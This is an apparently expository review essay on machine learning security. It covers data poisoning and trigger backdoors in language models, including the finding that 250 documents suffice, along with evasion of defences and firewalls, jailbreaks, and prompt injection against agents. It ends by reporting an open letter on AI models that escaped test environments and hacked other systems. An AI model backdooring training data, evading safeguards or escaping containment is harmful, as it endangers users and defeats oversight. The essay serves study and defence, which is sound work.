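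This is good evidence that TRIM works against the 2012 type of attack, since it protects overall accuracy. However, TRIM is limited to regression, and the defender must estimate how many examples are bad to decide how many to keep. An attacker can also avoid any outlier test by making the poison less extreme, though it then does less damage.

Backdoors require other methods, especially when the defender never sees the training data. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, searches a finished model for the change that would turn images of one class into another. In a normal model this change is scattered over most of the image, but in a backdoored one it tends to be small, like the yellow sticker, and the defender can then train the model to ignore it. Tang and colleagues found that an attacker can make the trigger harder for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct by also adding correctly labelled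 images that contain it.

Another defence, from Hong and colleagues, limits how much any single example can change the model during training. The technique comes from privacy research, where it stops a model from revealing individual records, so it may help against both poisoning and privacy leaks. Cinà and colleagues caution that researchers know little about how such protections interact. They also recommend ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can edit the data and logging every change.

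Their 2022 review had catalogued more than 70 defences for computer vision alone, but they still answer no to the question in the 2024 review's subtitle, "Are We There Yet?". Most defences work against only one kind of attack, and few researchers have tested them against an attacker who knows how they work. Biggio and his co-authors consider such tests the most pressing need, and they criticise their own field for studying unrealistic attackers. In the month of the award talk, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2022) wrote in their summary of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German research centre, that machine learning security still had no comprehensive theory or design method.

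### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Both reviews say that poisoning already happens in practice. Their best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users in 2016 and soon began making offensive statements. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) also lists Tay as a case of manipulation. The incident was poisoning in a broad sense if users' messages altered the model's later behaviour towards other people, but it was closer to an attack at test time if they only provoked bad replies in the same conversation. The reviews cite a newspaper report and do not establish which happened. In either case, Tay's users did not calculate poison examples, so the incident provides little evidence about the 2012 attack.

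In the reviews' other main example, a group of extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to manipulate Google's image search. This shows that people will tamper with data they can reach, but a search engine can return a mislabelled picture even if no classifier was trained on it.

In a survey by Kumar and colleagues (2020), organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The survey measured their concern, not how often attacks occur.

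The case that poisoning is a practical threat became stronger with language models, which learn from large amounts of public web text. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically alter some of this text, and estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to manipulation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, calculate that this share of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset.

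### 250 documents

Until then, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make larger models harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models grew.

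They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model received about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

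Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The team measured the gibberish by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

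Other backdoors showed the same pattern. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on chosen examples), made models obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues is a backdoor, because the model must work normally without the trigger, though they call it "denial of service", which makes it sound like the 2012 attack. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't show how many documents it would take to make a language model worse in general. That is plausibly harder, because an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to counteract what the model learns from the clean data. With a backdoor, adding more clean documents does little to change the model's response to the trigger, since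 they almost never contain it.

Even for backdoors, the study did not test whether one planted in the first phase of training survives the further training that developers use to make a language model helpful and safe before release. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small compared with leading systems, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

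An attacker must also get the 250 documents into the training data, where developers may filter them out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether an attacker can add text to other people's web pages at scale, whether web crawlers collect that text, whether it survives the developers' filtering, and whether it resurfaces when someone uses the model. The paper treats Wikipedia as a narrow route, at 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection. This figure is a share of documents, so it does not contradict the estimate for Dolma, which counts tokens.

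*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is the more relevant follow-up for the 2012 type of attack. Its experiments add gibberish, or English documents answered with French translations, to the training data of language models of four sizes. They measure general damage by comparing poisoned and clean models on clean text with no trigger, and they set the amount of poison as a share of all tokens. But the attacker is much weaker than the one Biggio, Nelson and Laskov imagined, because nobody calculates which text would do the most harm.

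## The RAID 2025 keynote: unreliable robustness tests, language models and agents

In his RAID keynote of 20 October 2025, Biggio divides the field's history into decades. From 2004 to 2014, researchers learned to attack simple classifiers. From 2014 to 2024, they proposed many defences for deep networks and struggled to tell which ones worked. He assigns the decade from 2024 to 2034 to attacks on language models and agents. Much of the keynote covers the second decade, and Biggio's main complaint is that robustness is hard to measure.

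### Why a failed attack proves little

A designer who wants to know a classifier's robust accuracy can look for a proof or run an attack. The proof, called a certificate, shows that no change within a set limit will make the classifier get a particular input wrong. An attack can only show that such a change exists, by finding one. Suppose a designer has 100 images, certifies 30 of them and finds adversarial examples for another 40. The remaining 30 could be robust or not, so the robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%.

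Certificates give the lower figure for robustness, and attacks give the higher one. Biggio notes that certificates are feasible only in simple cases, so researchers mostly report the higher figure. A weak attack raises it further. In *Security of Machine Learning*, their 2022 seminar summary, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues had already warned that most defences relied on heuristics and had no formal guarantees.

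A gradient attack finds adversarial examples by following the slope of the model's score, and some defences hide that slope without removing the adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* (Pintor, 2025), a set of slides by a Cagliari colleague of Biggio's, describes two ways this happens. The score can be flat around the input, so the gradient is zero, or jagged, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the score a step away. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. It makes the attack stall, which the designer may mistake for robustness.

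In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues developed automatic checks for such failures. Their co-authors include Biggio and Nicholas Carlini, who has broken several published defences. The team took four defences that others had already broken, attacked each on 100 inputs with settings like those its designers had used, and then repaired the attacks. All the attacks used projected gradient descent, as the 2013 evasion attack did.

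| Defence | Why the attack failed | Repair | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic gradients; the code also lost successful examples | Keep the best example; average the gradient over 100 nearby points | 58%, then 36%, then 6% |
| Distillation | Gradients of almost zero | Use the network's raw scores | 94%, then under 1% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Only 10 very small steps | 50 larger steps | 38%, then 9% |
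| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | The attack ignored the defence's detector | Attack the detector as well | 35%, then 0% |

Distillation had the largest drop. A network's last step converts its raw scores into probabilities. When the network is extremely confident, those probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that a small change to the input barely changes them, and the gradient vanishes. The raw scores still change, so an attacker can use their gradient instead.

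k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. A small change to an image can switch signals on or off, which makes the score jump. But the first drop, from 58% to 36%, had nothing to do with gradients. The attack code returned the last image it had tried, even when it had found an adversarial example earlier and moved past it. Biggio says in the keynote that widely used software libraries contained this mistake.

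Four defences that the team already knew to be broken can't show how common such mistakes are. The final version of the paper, from NeurIPS 2022, is better evidence. It covers more than 15 models in three domains, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that most of the reported evaluations were flawed.

An existing attack that tunes its own step size beat the repaired attack on Ensemble Diversity, cutting robust accuracy to 0% rather than 9%, but it did worse on k-Winners-Take-All, leaving 36% rather than 6%. Pintor and colleagues warn that if none of their checks finds a problem, the researcher knows only that the standard attacks ran properly. They suggest testing with no limit on how much the input can be changed. If robust accuracy doesn't then drop to zero, something is wrong with the attack.

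### Which attack to use

A researcher testing a defence therefore has to choose an attack carefully, but the literature is little help. Biggio complains in the keynote that there are too many new attack papers, "each claiming to outperform all the others". Researchers test these attacks on different models and with different amounts of computation.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks under equal conditions. The team ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, in 815 experiments (the keynote rounds this up to about 1,000 configurations). Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. For each image, the team recorded the smallest change with which any attack succeeded. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these best results, with 100% meaning that it always matched them.

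No attack scored 100% in every setting, and only a few scored well in all of them. An attack's score could also vary widely depending on whose code the team ran. On one test, APGD scored 91% in its inventors' version but 26% in a popular library, which restarted the attack five times by default and so used up its allowance. On another test, the inventors' version scored 39%, while a library that used a different loss function scored 97%. The team also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Someone who picked the wrong library could unknowingly report a weak defence as a strong one.

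AttackBench scores each attack only against the others, so it would not reveal a weakness that all of them missed. It also covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers. Biggio co-wrote the attack that ranks first in the category for changing as few pixels as possible. The team has published its code, so others can check the ranking.

### A firewall that improved

The keynote's most hopeful example comes from web security. Suppose a website's login form inserts the visitor's input directly into a database command. An attacker can type a username followed by the symbols that mark a comment, which makes the database ignore the rest of the command, including the password check. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. A web application firewall is designed to block such requests before they reach the site.

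ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, can use 62 expert-written rules against SQL injection. Each rule that matches a request adds 2 to 5 points, and the firewall blocks the request if the total passes a threshold. In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) kept the rules but learned their weights from examples. They then attacked this version with a program that rewrites a malicious request without changing its effect, for example by inserting comments or changing the case of letters. The program makes random changes and keeps those that lower the firewall's score. Finally, they added rewritten attacks to the training data, which is a form of adversarial training.

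According to the keynote, learning raised detection from 60% to more than 95%, and adversarial training raised robustness from 40% to more than 90%. The paper supports the direction of both claims, but neither pair of figures matches either of its two datasets taken alone. The table shows the share of attacks detected when all 62 rules are in use and 1% of legitimate requests trigger false alarms, with ranges covering six learned models.

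| Dataset and attacks | Original weights | Learned weights | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, ordinary | 61% | 83–87% | 84–87% |
| First dataset, rewritten | 39% | 58–64% | 80–85% |
| Second dataset, ordinary | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Second dataset, rewritten | 31% | 70–98% | 93–98% |

The keynote's starting figures match the first dataset, but its final figures match the second. ModSecurity also normally runs with a smaller set of rules than the comparison used, and that smaller set already caught 93% of the ordinary attacks in the second dataset and 60% of the rewritten ones. That leaves less room for improvement than the table suggests, though the gain against rewritten attacks is still large.

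Floris and colleagues used the same rewriting program for training and testing, although it searched for new attacks against each model. An attacker using other techniques might succeed more often, and the researchers acknowledge that their models remain vulnerable to new attacks. Two co-authors work at Pluribus One, Biggio's company.

Biggio cautiously concludes from work like this that securing a model in isolation is hard, but may help where the input is low-dimensional and the attacker is constrained. The firewall's model receives only 62 yes-or-no inputs, and the attacker cannot change them freely, because the request must still work as a database command. Floris and colleagues found that rewriting an attack got past more than a third of the rules, left others unaffected, and triggered some that the original attack had not. Adversarial training shifted weight towards the rules that rewriting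 could not evade or had triggered by accident, so traces of the rewriting helped the model detect attacks. An attacker who can adjust every pixel of an image has far more freedom, which helps explain why adversarial training achieves less on images.

Constraining the attacker is not enough by itself to prevent evasion. The keynote also covers MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from a program's raw bytes. The attacker has to keep the program working but can add padding bytes that never run, and Biggio's group evaded MalConv by adding a few of them. Because the network reads so many bytes, the attacker has plenty of places to make changes without breaking the program.

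### Protection, testing and monitoring

Biggio had been proposing practical remedies for these problems since 2022, when he called for tools to debug robustness tests, and for tests that scale, in an ICML workshop talk. Debugging tools might also reveal that a model has learned an accidental pattern in its data.

That October, in his ETSI conference slides *AI Security*, Biggio (2022) proposed building security into MLOps, the process companies use to collect data and to train, release and update models. He called the result MLSecOps and divided it into three parts. Protection means training robust models and cleaning their data. Testing means attacking and debugging a model before release. Monitoring means detecting and blocking attacks while the model is in use.

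At the seminar that Biggio and colleagues summarised, Kathrin Grosse, then also at Cagliari, presented 15 interviews and a survey of 139 people on machine learning security in practice. She reported that real systems were often more complex than those in research papers, and that companies often gave machine learning security less attention than measures such as access control. Testing also has to continue after release because, as Pintor points out, an updated malware detector can be better on average and still miss a malicious app that the old version caught.

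Testing is the best developed part of the programme because it has the attack-failure checks and AttackBench. Monitoring has weaker support. One of Biggio's two examples of it at ETSI was Deep Neural Rejection, his group's own method for rejecting adversarial examples. Pintor notes that detectors need less compute than adversarial training but that attackers can bypass them, as the repaired attack bypassed the detector from Turning a Weakness into a Strength.

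Measuring AI security is still a research problem outside Cagliari too. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme of an April meeting in Washington, lists frameworks for measuring it among the subjects to examine.

### Language models and the missing definition

Near the end of the keynote, Biggio contrasts older research with research on language models. The older work studied "toy problems" with a clear mathematical formulation, yet made little progress in more than twenty years because reliable evaluation was so difficult. Research on language models studies more realistic attacks, but security there is ill-defined because nobody has a clear definition of alignment, which roughly means that a model behaves as people intend. Without a clear definition, researchers cannot say exactly what counts as a successful attack, so evaluation becomes even harder. Biggio's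 group also works on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safeguards.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had made much the same argument months earlier in *Position*, subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". In a typical image test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels and succeeds if the label comes out wrong. A jailbreak has no comparable limit, since the attacker may type anything, and someone must decide whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat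 a result.

Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the work on attack failures, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But other researchers agree with at least part of the assessment. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a description of a later Dagstuhl seminar, calls existing methods for conventional machine learning insufficient for language models.

Rando and colleagues also discuss more optimistic views. Some researchers say that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but reply that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Others think jailbreaks may be an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier must give the right answer for every image, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in all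 circumstances. However, an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

Another optimistic view is that the problems look harder because researchers are finally working on the real ones. The limit on pixel changes was always a convenient stand-in for security, as critics of the older work had complained. On this view, the earlier clarity that Biggio misses came from leaving out most of what an attacker can do. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular defence works.

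Biggio's explanation fits jailbreaks better than it fits attacks on agents. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear. If the goal is to make the agent send an email without permission, a tester can check whether it sent one. The tester needs a list of what the agent may do, but not a definition of alignment. Finding the worst attack is still hard because the attacker can write anything, but the problem is defined well enough to measure progress.

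### Resilience of the whole system

Biggio ends the keynote with threats that nobody can foresee. He still recommends the tutorial's proactive approach, but better tests cannot solve this problem because designers can only simulate attacks they have thought of. He asks for research on making AI resilient "also from a systems perspective", especially now that companies are deploying agents. This could mean limiting what a model can access, so that one successful attack does less damage.

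*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* had already argued in 2020 that machine learning could borrow from systems security, where engineers protect large programs that nobody fully understands. It also pointed out that monitoring is difficult because a defender often cannot tell an attack from an unusual but genuine input.

Rando and colleagues are more wary of this approach. They agree that layers of safeguards have protected users, but argue that outsiders can't test them rigorously when they are complicated and secret. Biggio's proposal could therefore worsen the measurement problem he complains about, unless companies let researchers examine the whole system.

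A year after the keynote, Biggio and 419 other scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Another signatory was Giovanni Apruzzese, whose criticism of gradient attacks came up in the discussion of the tutorial. The letter responds to incidents in which AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking to adopt strong containment immediately and keep such models disconnected from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set standards for alignment and for containment that allows more access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would track them and eventually make the reports public.

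*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a September paper that Biggio co-wrote shortly before the keynote, addresses how to report security incidents involving compromised agents.

According to both the letter and the keynote, a model's own defences are not enough and the system around it must limit the damage. The keynote is about people who manipulate a model, whereas the letter is about breaches that the model itself may cause, for example because its goals are misaligned. Containment can help in both cases, and disconnecting a model from the internet does not require defining alignment. But an agent that has to read web pages or send email cannot work offline. For such agents, the signatories say, organisations must balance the actions they permit against a "currently limited ability" to predict what the model will do.
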